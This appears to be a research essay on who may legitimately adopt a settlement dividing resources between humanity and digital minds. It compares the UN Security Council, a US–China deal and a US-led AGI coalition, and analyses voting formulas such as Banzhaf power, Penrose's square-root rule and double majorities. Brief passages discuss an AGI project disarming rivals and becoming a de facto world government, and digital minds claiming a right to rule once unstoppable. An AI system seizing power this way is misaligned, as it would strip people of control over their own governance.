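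On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France convened the meeting and argued that AI was the Council's business because AI spreads expertise useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for common standards for testing models and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). France wanted an international framework, while the United States opposed a global regulator. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI telling the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". The Council cannot make those decisions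 as long as the United States holds a veto and opposes a global regulator.

The veto would cause a different problem if Washington changed its mind. A Council decision with no end date stays in force until the Council replaces it, and any permanent member can veto the replacement. If the Council adopted the example settlement, either the United States or China could keep it in force even if the other 14 members wanted to end it.

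### How the other states came to accept the veto

The great powers drafted the UN Charter before most of its future members saw it. Van der Merwe and Hadshar trace the drafting in *Research note on the UN Charter*, which they call rough and tentative. The American official Leo Pasvolsky began planning a world body in 1939, and a State Department committee later met 45 times in nine months. By the end of 1943, the American draft had a small council with a veto for the great powers, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on the outline at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944.

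American accounts tend to present the Charter as almost entirely American. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think this understates the work of British officials, who sometimes let the United States take the credit to keep American voters' support. China and the Soviet Union contributed little to the drafting.

Fifty states signed the finished text in San Francisco in June 1945, after two months of talks. The smaller states had won some changes, including a wider right of discussion for the Assembly and an explicit right of self-defence, which Latin American governments wanted in order to keep their regional defence pact. They barely changed the veto. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, proposed removing it from decisions about settling disputes peacefully, but his proposal failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The great powers' voting formula then passed by 30 votes to 2, again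 with 15 abstentions.

Many delegates disliked the formula but thought the alternative was no organisation at all. The American Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Congress had made clear that it would insist on a veto. Senator Tom Connally, one of the American delegates, tore up a copy of the draft in front of the others to show them what defeating the veto would mean. The great powers also assured the delegates that they would not use the veto wilfully to obstruct the Council. By August 1946 the Soviet Union was vetoing membership for Ireland and Portugal.

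Smaller states had hoped to reopen the matter. The Charter put a proposal for a review conference on the Assembly's agenda for 1955, but no such conference has met. Every permanent member must ratify any amendment, so each can protect its own veto. Van der Merwe and Hadshar note that the only amendments so far adjusted the UN to its growing membership.

The governments at San Francisco did consent to the veto, and a state could stay out of the United Nations. But nearly a third of the world's people lived in colonies and other dependent territories in 1945, and the 142 countries that have joined since had to accept the existing veto. France owes its seat largely to Winston Churchill, who wanted another European power to balance American influence. The alliances of a single year might likewise determine who controls a permanent settlement in the next century.

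### Governing others for their own good

The League of Nations had given some of the same powers authority over people who took no part in the decision. After the First World War, its founding covenant placed former German colonies and Ottoman provinces under "mandates", on the assumption that their inhabitants could not yet govern themselves. It described the inhabitants' well-being as "a sacred trust of civilisation". Territories judged nearly ready for independence, such as Syria, became class A mandates. Those in class C, including Nauru and what is now Namibia, could be run almost as part of the ruling state.

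The covenant made the inhabitants' wishes a principal consideration in choosing the ruler of a class A mandate. An American commission toured Syria in 1919 and found strong opposition to French rule. France took the country by force the following year, and the American government did not publish the findings until 1922.

Britain, Australia and New Zealand held the mandate for Nauru jointly, and as trustees they wanted its phosphate for fertiliser. Britain and Australia each took 42% and New Zealand took 16%, at prices that favoured their own farmers. By the time Nauru became independent in 1968, after two decades as a UN trust territory, miners had stripped about a third of the island. Nauru sued Australia, which agreed in 1993 to pay A$107 million.

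The mandates did bring some accountability. A League commission read annual reports and questioned the officials responsible, scrutiny that few colonial governments had faced before. But it could not inspect the territories, and inhabitants had to send their complaints through the government they were complaining about.

Great powers that divided resources with digital minds could be trustees for both sides. They would claim to represent humans who had not chosen them, and they might also hold the digital minds' 99% in trust while taxing those minds' labour. Nauru's inhabitants could go to court after they became a state, but a digital mind without legal personality could not sue its trustee.

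### Washington and Beijing start talking

The United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers and about 21% of the world's people. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. Its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to the official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

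Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the meeting that the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls more generally for AI to remain under human control. Without a written commitment, other countries would find it hard to hold either government to the agreement.

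The two governments are also still rivals. In the week of the summit, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump said the next day that the two countries could build safeguards together and described them as the only leading players, but added that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The two sides were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

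Neither government has claimed to speak for humanity about digital minds. They would not need to if they only wanted to limit the minds in their own data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union did not need the world's permission to limit their own missiles. Such a deal would cover most digital minds if they ran where the computing power is today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a comparable restraint. States would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could continue safely, and people would keep the safe applications they already have. Such an agreement postpones a decision that the example settlement would make permanently.

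The 1% share is different because the two governments would be giving up the claims of some 6.4 billion people in other countries. Spain and Portugal similarly agreed in 1494 on a line through the Atlantic to divide the lands that Europeans were starting to reach. They did not consult the people who lived there, and France, England and the Dutch ignored the line once they had the ships to do so. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), but an agreement between two countries would still leave out nearly four fifths of humanity.

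### A convention in one month

A single state could instead invite others to join it on its own terms. The United States already leads a group on technology supply chains. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a much more ambitious gathering that would cover nearly everything in the example settlement. His plan is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes that its authors describe as work in progress and mostly do not plan to pursue.

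MacAskill's proposal concerns an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological progress about as dramatically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when that period began. A panel of experts would decide when it had begun, guided by AI benchmarks, investment and economic data. During the pause, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on matters that existing law barely covers, including rights for digital beings, limits on the kinds of AI that people may create, and rules for resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal the American models.

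The delegates would provide input, but MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still be "calling the shots". He does not rule out giving other countries more power, but he would not push for it because he thinks it would make American agreement much less likely. He cites the UN as a precedent, since he regards its Charter as almost entirely American.

He gives several reasons for holding the convention at that moment. A declared threshold would turn gradual change into an event that politicians and the public could respond to. Governments would understand the danger better than they do now and could use more capable AI to help them deliberate. A country more than a month ahead of its rivals could pause without losing its lead. The delegates might agree to extend the pause or to delay a race for space resources.

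MacAskill raises most of the obvious objections. One is that grand schemes for world order have disappointed before. He replies that treaties on specific subjects have done better, and cites the WTO and the treaties on nuclear proliferation, the ozone layer and chemical weapons. The WTO is an awkward example, because countries joined it partly in response to American and European threats to withdraw from the old trade agreement. Another objection is that a leading United States would have no reason to stop. He answers that a convention would lower the risk of theft, supply cuts or a pre-emptive attack, and that political leaders are uneasy about losing control and don't act only from narrow national interest.

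He also considers whether the treaties would have any force once the United States had overwhelming power. He replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could require further AI development to take place in an international project. He concedes that the plan helps most if progress speeds up over months or a few years, because the delegates would arrive too late if the speed-up took only days or weeks.

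MacAskill wants the convention to meet while other countries can still steal models, withhold chipmaking equipment or threaten nuclear retaliation. That timing makes sense for countries that can bargain with chip factories or nuclear weapons, but Malawi has no such leverage. One reader of the proposal warned that governments that don't expect an intelligence explosion might make large concessions because they think they will never have to honour them.

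A month is also very short. The San Francisco conference took two months to finish a text of about 9,000 words whose main points the great powers had already settled. MacAskill answers that most constitutional drafting happens before a convention opens. That makes the plan more practical, but whoever prepares the draft will then decide most of the final text. This would matter less if the convention produced only temporary rules.

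### The first AGI project as a world government

MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar consider a future in which nobody sets out to govern the world. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), they ask what happens if one project builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, long before anyone else does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

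1. If its builders can control an AGI at all, they must decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious candidate is the project's own board.
2. In a large enough intelligence explosion, the AGI soon leads to systems far more capable than any human.
3. Those systems could let the project automate nearly all of the economy, disarm its rivals and take control of resources in space.
4. Unless others quickly stopped it, the project would then decide what happened to everyone, and would in effect be a world government.

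The conclusion depends on how fast the advantage grows, how long it keeps growing and how few actors share it. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that nobody knows these things, and they list other possibilities, including one in which competitors soon catch up. A company is less likely to reach this position than a government, because its own state could monitor it and take it over.

They think the scenario, if realistic, strengthens the case for a project run by several democratic governments under an interim agreement that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years. The agreement would fix each member's voting weight in advance and promise outsiders major benefits and respect for their sovereignty. They do not claim that this arrangement would be best all things considered.

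Their case for leaving most countries out is partly arithmetical. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from several hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. They also note that future people, animals and digital minds would have no representation under either arrangement. And in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

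The calculation makes sense if the aim is to include many different moral views, since the first hundred million people probably hold most of them, but it is a poor guide to rights. Leaving out a factor of ten means excluding nine people in ten, each of whom would lose a claim to resources. The absence of future people and digital minds does not excuse leaving out people who could take part today. The survey is a fair reason to worry about autocracy, but people outside the coalition could not vote out its rulers, so they would also live under unaccountable rule.

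The interim term is the best part of the proposal, because a coalition that had to renegotiate every few years could not honestly sign a settlement with no end date.

### The example settlement under three great-power mandates

The table assumes that each body adopts the example settlement as written. The coalition is the group of democracies, led by the United States, that MacAskill and Hadshar describe.

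| Test | Security Council | US–China agreement | US-led coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | UN members accepted the Council's authority over peace and security, not over humanity's share. | Each government can limit its own data centres, but has no authority over other countries' claims. | Members' parliaments can approve the text for their own people only. |
| Representation | Fifteen states vote, and five can veto. | About 21% of humanity has a government at the table. | Perhaps a tenth of humanity does. |
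| Accountability | Votes are public, but nobody can remove a permanent member. | Private talks and unwritten promises leave little to check. | Voters can punish leaders in member states. |
| Competence | It can order inspections, but a permanent member can veto them. | It covers about 90% of leading computing power if each side can verify the other's count. | It covers most of that power, but not China's share. |
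| Treatment of dissenters | Ordinary members must comply even if they object. | Other states keep their legal claims but may be unable to use them. | Outsiders receive benefits and assurances, but no vote. |
| Revisability | One permanent member can keep the settlement in force. | Only the two parties can renegotiate it. | The coalition's interim term conflicts with a settlement that has no end date. |

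### Does the power to enforce give a right to decide?

The best argument for a great-power mandate is that a share nobody can enforce is worth very little. Weak countries have the most to lose in a race for unclaimed resources, so they may gain more from an unfair settlement that lasts than from a fair one that collapses. Joseph Raz, whose conditions for legitimate authority Lefkowitz applies to international law, also thinks a political authority normally needs effective power to coordinate what people do.

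This shows that the great powers must take part, but not that they may set the terms. A bank needs strong guards, but the guards have no say in whose money is in the vault. The great powers' conduct also makes it harder for them to ask for trust. The Global Governance Forum's *Beyond Dog-Eat-Dog* argues that states lose the moral authority to insist on international rules when they break rules they wrote, such as the UN Charter's ban on using force against other countries.

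Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected more generally in *The Social Contract* (1762) that if strength created a right to rule, the right would pass to whoever became stronger. Digital minds could come to outnumber and outpace humans. If the United States may decide humanity's share today because nobody can stop it, digital minds could claim the same right once nobody can stop them. Humans would do better to rely on a principle that still protects them when they are weak.

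The great powers can still fairly ask for some control over what they are expected to enforce. In 1945 many governments imagined that the Security Council would have substantial forces of its own, which made a veto seem more important to the states that would supply them. Cold War tensions soon ended that plan, but the permanent members kept a veto over much else. A narrower veto would let the United States or China refuse to send its own forces or to cut off its own chip exports, but would not let either decide whether humanity's share of resources is 1% or 10%.

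## Choosing a voting formula

A body that includes more than the great powers has to decide how much each member's vote counts. A voting formula sets how many votes each member casts (its weight) and how many votes a proposal needs to pass (the threshold). Changing either can change who controls the decision.

### One state, one vote

Governments representing 8.8% of humanity could adopt a General Assembly resolution by a two-thirds majority. That majority is 129 of the 193 members, and the 129 least populous have about 727 million people between them, according to the 2026 figures in Worldometer's *Population by country*, which draws on UN estimates. The world has 8.3 billion people, according to *All countries*, a table from INED, the French institute for population studies.

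The 97 least populous states form a simple majority and represent 3.4% of humanity. Any 65 states can block a two-thirds majority of all members, and the 65 least populous have about 78 million people in total, fewer than Germany.

That coalition of 129 will probably never form, because Cuba, Israel, Sweden and Tuvalu would have to vote together. But countries with large populations do get outvoted in the Assembly. China and India, for example, both voted against the 2005 cloning declaration, which passed.

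The case for the rule is that a small people can lose as much as a large one and has fewer other ways to defend itself. If votes were allocated by population, Tuvalu, with 9,362 inhabitants, would have practically no say in a settlement that bound it permanently.

### Votes by population

If votes were weighted by population, seven states (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) would hold a majority, with 51.1% of the world's people. Eighteen states would hold two thirds of the votes. India and China, with about 35%, could together block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

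Weighting votes by population counts each person equally, but governments would still cast the votes. By V-Dem's classification, autocracies would cast about half the votes if each state had one, and about three quarters if votes were proportional to population. Population weighting would therefore give more influence to governments that their own people cannot remove.

They would also give governments a reason to dispute the count. China would want to include Taiwan's people, and a host state might want to include its digital minds.

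### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes can differ widely from its voting power, which is how often its choice changes the outcome. The usual measure is the Banzhaf index, which Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, applies to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). To calculate it, one lists every combination of members that could pass a proposal. A member is critical to a winning combination if the others would lose without it. Then:

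Banzhaf index of a member = number of combinations to which it is critical ÷ sum of those numbers for all members

Suppose state A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51. Three combinations win: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical to all three, because none of them would win without it. B and C are each critical to only one, the combination in which they vote with A alone. A therefore accounts for three of the five cases in which a state is critical, which gives it 60% of the power. B and C have 20% each, even though B has 49 votes and C has 1.

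If the threshold rises from 51 to 52, A and C can no longer win without B. A and B now have half the power each, and C has none, though nobody's number of votes has changed.

In the early council of what became the European Union, Luxembourg had a vote that normally could not affect the outcome. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision normally needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could make a difference only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. A small state offered a few votes on a settlement would need to check whether those votes could ever change the outcome under the proposed threshold.

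The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin to decide its vote. In practice, allies vote together more often than chance would produce. The index can therefore show how much influence a set of rules gives a member before anyone knows the issue, but it cannot predict a particular vote.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, asked in 1946 how many votes each country should have if every person in the world is to have the same influence. He showed that giving countries votes in proportion to their populations favours people in large countries.

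A citizen's vote changes a world body's decision only if it decides her country's vote and her country's vote decides the outcome. Suppose everyone in a country of *n* people votes yes or no at random. The chance that the others split evenly, making one person's vote decisive, is about 0.8 ÷ √*n*. That is about 1 in 1,250 in a country of one million people and about 1 in 2,500 in a country of four million, so quadrupling the population only halves the chance.

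To make up for this, the larger country's delegate needs twice the voting power, although the country has four times the people. In general, a country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population. When a body has many members and none is dominant, allocating votes by the same square-root rule comes close to producing this distribution of power, provided the threshold for passing a decision is suitable.

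Under this rule, India would have nearly 400 times as many votes as Tuvalu, compared with about 158,000 times as many if votes were proportional to population. India would hold 4.6% of all votes and the United States 2.2%. A majority would require about 36 states.

The weak point in the argument for square-root voting is its assumption that each citizen's vote is like an independent coin toss. Neighbours share newspapers, employers and fears, so they tend to vote alike. If nearly everyone in a large country holds the same view, the delegate speaks for all of them, and weights closer to population represent them better. The derivation also requires that citizens decide how their delegate votes, which people in autocracies do not. In 2007 Poland campaigned for square-root votes in the Council of the European Union, but the other governments rejected the proposal.

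### Votes for contributors at the IMF

The IMF lends to states in financial trouble, and its members' votes depend mainly on what they pay in. Each member has a quota, loosely based on the size of its economy, which determines its contribution and how much it can borrow. It gets one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million units and a total of 4,459 votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. Ethiopia therefore has 0.09% of all votes, although it has 1.7% of the world's people.

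According to Petróczy's figures, the United States has 16.49% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, followed by Japan with 6.14% and China with 6.08%. Nine of the 191 members together hold a simple majority. Amendments and changes to quotas need 85% of the votes. The United States is the only member that can veto them alone, because the other 190 members together have only 83.51%.

Petróczy calculates that under simple majority rule, the United States has 23.26% of the voting power, well above its share of the votes. Under the 85% rule, its voting power index falls to 2.91%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's. Few combinations of members reach 85%, and those that do would fall short if they lost almost any large member, so all the large members are critical nearly as often as the United States. The index therefore does not reveal the US veto, because it does not distinguish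 a member that can always block a proposal alone from one that can usually block it with a little support from others.

Petróczy finds that a threshold of 58% or 60% would bring members' power closest to their share of the votes. At 58% the United States would have 16.94% of the power. But only about 26% of possible combinations of members could then pass a proposal, compared with roughly half under a simple majority. A higher threshold better protects those who would lose from a decision, but it makes every decision harder to reach.

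Weights based on contributions also tend to go out of date. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), while its share of IMF votes rose much less. Many observers think frustration over this was one reason China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China has 26.4% of the votes there, and the United States is not a member. The United States let its share of IMF votes fall over the years to make room for new members, but kept enough to retain its veto.

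Members struggle to agree even on changes that would barely alter their shares. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in every quota. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025) records that nearly two years later, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented, still too few for the increase to take effect. The IMF later moved the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026.

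A veto can also affect what people are willing to say. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* reports that some members felt pressure to censor themselves on climate change while the American administration was attacking the IMF's work on it. In a body dividing resources with digital minds, poor states might likewise avoid proposing 10% if they knew a large contributor would accept only 1%.

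### Schwartzberg's average

Joseph Schwartzberg, an American geographer, wanted the General Assembly to take binding decisions, and thought powerful states would allow this only if its votes better reflected the world. In *Transforming the United Nations System* (2013) he proposed giving each state the average of three shares:

weight = (share of population + share of contributions + share of membership) ÷ 3

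Each member has the same share of membership, 1/193, or 0.52%. Current populations and the UN's scale of contributions for 2025 to 2027 give rough estimates of the other two shares. The United States has 4.2% of the members' population and owes 22% of the budget, so its weight is (4.2 + 22 + 0.52) ÷ 3, or 8.9%. China's weight is 12.5%, India's is 6.5%, and Tuvalu's is 0.17%, almost all of it from membership.

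The table compares the formulas.

| Formula | United States | China | India | Ethiopia | Fewest states with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 97 |
| Population | 4.2% | 17% | 18% | 1.7% | 7 |
| Square root of population | 2.2% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% | about 36 |
| Schwartzberg's average | 8.9% | 12.5% | 6.5% | 0.7% | about 18 |
| IMF votes | 16.5% | 6.1% | 2.6% | 0.09% | 9 |

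Averaging the three shares is a sensible compromise, since no state does as badly as it would under its least favourable formula. The reason for counting them equally is less clear. If contributions counted for half and the other two for a quarter each, the American weight would rise to about 12% and India's would fall to about 5%. A state could also make up for a small population by paying more, which is hard to justify when the vote concerns how much every human receives.

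### Double majorities

A body can require a proposal to pass under each of two principles instead of averaging them. Most laws in the Council of the European Union need the support of 55% of member states containing 65% of the EU's people. Amendments to the IMF's founding articles need acceptance by three fifths of the members with 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. The Seabed Authority's chambers apply the same idea to groups of states with different interests.

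Suppose a settlement needed approval from two thirds of the world's states, and those states had to contain two thirds of its people. At least 129 governments, representing about 5.5 billion people, would have to agree. Neither the seven most populous states nor the 129 least populous could impose a settlement on the rest.

Sixty-five small states with 0.9% of humanity could still block a decision, and so could India and China by themselves. The EU limits the power of its largest members by requiring at least four states to block a law on grounds of population. A world body could set a higher number, perhaps ten, so that no pair of governments could hold out for a private reward.

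A decision on a permanent share can wait if a minority blocks it, but an emergency cap on new digital minds cannot. A simple double majority, meaning 97 states that together have half the world's people, would be a reasonable threshold for a cap that expires after a year.

### Intelsat

MacAskill's preferred model for governing AGI is Intelsat. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964, and it owned and ran the first worldwide communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes Intelsat's voting system.

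Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from its international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. American officials had kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks, partly because they expected both to demand one vote per state.

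The United States could not make fourteen kinds of important decision alone. They needed its votes plus another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If members did not agree within 60 days, the extra 12.5% fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

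The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and added an assembly in which each country had one vote.

All sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make that trade over AGI if it expects its lead to grow. An interim agreement protects the weaker members only if they will still have bargaining power when it ends.

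### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill applies the model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note with a draft treaty in its appendix. He expects many details to be wrong and offers them for criticism. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would build AGI together and ban large training runs outside the project.

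Only countries could vote, and their votes would depend on how much equity they owned. The United States would hold 52% and the eight other founders 15% together. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that agreed not to train frontier models. Half of that 10% would be divided equally between countries and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

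Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. In the main proposal, major decisions, including what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

Suppose that each of the four groups votes as a bloc. This is plausible for the eight founders other than the United States, since MacAskill wants the smaller democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington. The United States and the other founders together have 67% of the votes, just over two thirds. Without the United States, the other three groups have 48%. Without the other eight founders, a proposal can have enough votes but only one founder in favour. Every proposal therefore needs both the United States and the other founders, and the remaining two groups have no voting power.

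The draft treaty has a weaker rule, which requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the separate test for founders. Under this rule, the United States and whichever countries had bought the 23% could pass a major decision with 75% of the votes, even if all eight of its co-founders objected.

If companies buy the whole 23%, the United States could take every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. Company shares carry no votes, so the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points of equity, or 67.5%, just over the required two thirds. It could also have this power on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. The treaty could prevent this by requiring two thirds of all equity rather than two thirds of the voting equity, or by including the founders' test, but the draft does neither.

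The Banzhaf index summarises these results:

| Rule | United States | Eight other founders | Countries in good standing | Buyers of the 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Main proposal, major decisions | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Draft treaty, major decisions, countries buy the 23% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Draft treaty, major decisions, companies buy the 23% | 100% | 0% | 0% | No votes |

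The results depend on bloc voting. Under the main proposal, if three founders with average shares refused, the United States and the remaining five would have about 61% of the votes and would need support from elsewhere. The 10% would then matter if it carries votes. The draft is unclear about whether it does, because it promises countries outside the project a share of the profits and lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

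The countries with the votes could take away another country's share of the 10%, because whether a country is in good standing is itself a major decision. The shares would also not be enough for a seat on the project's board, which requires more than 1% of the investment. If every UN member qualified, India's share would be about 0.9% and Tuvalu's less than 0.03%.

MacAskill defends the American majority as realistic. He thinks that without such a project the United States would probably dominate AGI anyway, and its allies would have no say. His plan also restrains the United States by means other than votes. Each founding country's leaders could switch off the project's data centres, a power that might be worth far more to New Zealand than its votes. If feasible, engineers would also split the encrypted model among the founders, so that using it required two thirds of them to agree.

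He calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but accepts it because he thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. The nine founders have a combined population of about 768 million, or 9% of humanity.

That may be worth accepting to keep a single country from controlling AGI, but the same votes could also decide who gets new resources. The draft promises countries in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" without defining "fair". Its list of major decisions doesn't include dividing resources, so unless the members added it, the United States alone could decide humanity's share by a simple majority.

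### Does the vote belong to a state or a person?

Every formula rests on a view about who the vote belongs to. With one vote per state, it belongs to the state, whatever its size. Population weights and Penrose's rule treat it as belonging to individual people, though governments cast it for them. At the IMF and in MacAskill's project, it belongs to whoever paid, as in a company. Schwartzberg divides it among states, people and those who paid.

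Votes in proportion to contributions make sense for a loan fund, because the members who put in the most money have the most to lose from bad loans. They don't suit a division of unclaimed resources such as the asteroids, because nobody has paid for those, and people in Germany have contributed no more than people in Ethiopia. If the states that supply computing power counted as the contributors, and votes followed their share of the leading AI supercomputers, the United States would have 75% of the votes and could pass anything alone, even under a two-thirds rule.

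A decision about the whole species concerns people first, because each of them would lose a claim, so population should count and a large number of people should have to agree. States should count too, since a people with its own language and institutions could otherwise be outvoted permanently in a world where seven countries have half the population. Of the formulas considered here, a double majority best fits the example settlement's 1% share. It should require at least two thirds of all states and two thirds of all people. Absences and abstentions should count as refusals, and blocking the decision should take a minimum number of states.

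Contributors have a better claim to extra votes on how to run the cap. The states that pay for inspections and carry them out know what is practical, and a badly designed inspection can be replaced. They could have extra votes on budgets and methods but not on the size of the human share.

Even a double majority of two thirds would count only the votes of governments. By V-Dem's classification, autocracies govern more than two thirds of humanity, so if they all voted in favour, they would meet the population threshold alone, and the other states needed to reach 129 could be very small. The settlement could then pass without the support of any large democracy, and without anyone having asked most of the 5.5 billion people counted as agreeing to it.

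## Binding states that refuse

Suppose 129 states with two thirds of the world's people approve the example settlement. The other 64 may have voted against it, failed to send a delegate or never been invited. A voting formula can determine whether the proposal passes, but the 64 still need a legal or moral reason to obey it.

### A treaty binds only its parties

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party state without its consent. *Article 34*, a chapter in a legal commentary on the Convention, traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, but adds that the rule is not absolute.

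The Convention makes it harder to give a non-party duties than benefits. Under Article 35, a non-party takes on an obligation only if the parties intend it to and it expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Under Article 36, a non-party's consent to a benefit is presumed until it indicates otherwise, and it must meet any conditions the parties attach if it uses the benefit. The parties could therefore offer people in a refusing state their portion of the human 1% for as long as that state observed the cap on new digital minds. Under Article 37, however, the parties could usually withdraw the offer unless they had meant it to be irrevocable.

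Article 38 leaves room for a treaty rule to bind everyone if it also becomes customary law.

### Custom and its limits

In 1969 Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom obliged West Germany to accept a 1958 treaty's method for dividing the bed of the North Sea. West Germany had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The International Court of Justice ruled for West Germany by 11 votes to 6. It accepted that a treaty rule can become custom within a short time, but only if states follow it extensively and almost uniformly, including the states whose interests it specially affects.

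The cap on digital minds specially affects the states that host them. If the United States and China ignored it, compliance by 190 countries with few data centres would hardly make it customary international law.

Even after a custom forms, it does not bind a persistent objector, a state that opposed the rule from the start. In a 1951 case over Norway's fishing limits, Britain relied on a supposed rule that a state could close off a bay only if its mouth was at most ten nautical miles wide. The Court found no such general rule and added that it would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it. This exemption favors states with large legal departments. A small foreign ministry may not notice that a rule is forming, and a state that becomes independent after a rule has formed cannot object in time.

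Peremptory norms bind even persistent objectors. These are rules so basic that no state may depart from them, and any treaty that conflicts with one is void. In 2022 the UN's International Law Commission published a list of examples that includes the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. A norm needs acceptance from a very large and representative majority of states to become peremptory, but not from every state.

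A state can invoke a peremptory norm and still not get its case heard. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda over atrocities committed during the war in eastern Congo. In 2006 the International Court of Justice confirmed that the ban on genocide is peremptory, but declined to hear the case because Rwanda had not accepted its jurisdiction.

A numerical cap and a 1% share are nowhere near being peremptory norms, and such norms are more likely to help a state that refuses. The Commission's list includes the right of peoples to self-determination, and under the UN's two main human rights treaties, this right means no people may be deprived of its own means of subsistence. A government could argue that a settlement that left its people hungry was void, though lawyers might dispute whether the subsistence clause is itself peremptory.

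### What a new body could demand of outsiders

In September 1948, members of a Jewish militant group in Jerusalem assassinated Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator. Israel was not yet a UN member, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a non-member. In its 1949 Reparation opinion, the Court answered that it could, reasoning that fifty states, the vast majority of the international community at the time, had been able to create an organisation whose legal existence even non-members had to recognise. Israel paid the UN $54,628 the following year.

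A body founded by 129 states could rely on this opinion if a non-party refused to deal with it or harmed its inspectors. But the opinion only let the UN pursue a claim based on duties that states already had, such as protecting foreign officials, and did not let founders impose new duties on non-parties. The settlement body could demand compensation for a murdered inspector, but could not use the opinion to make the United States limit its digital minds.

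### Consent given in advance

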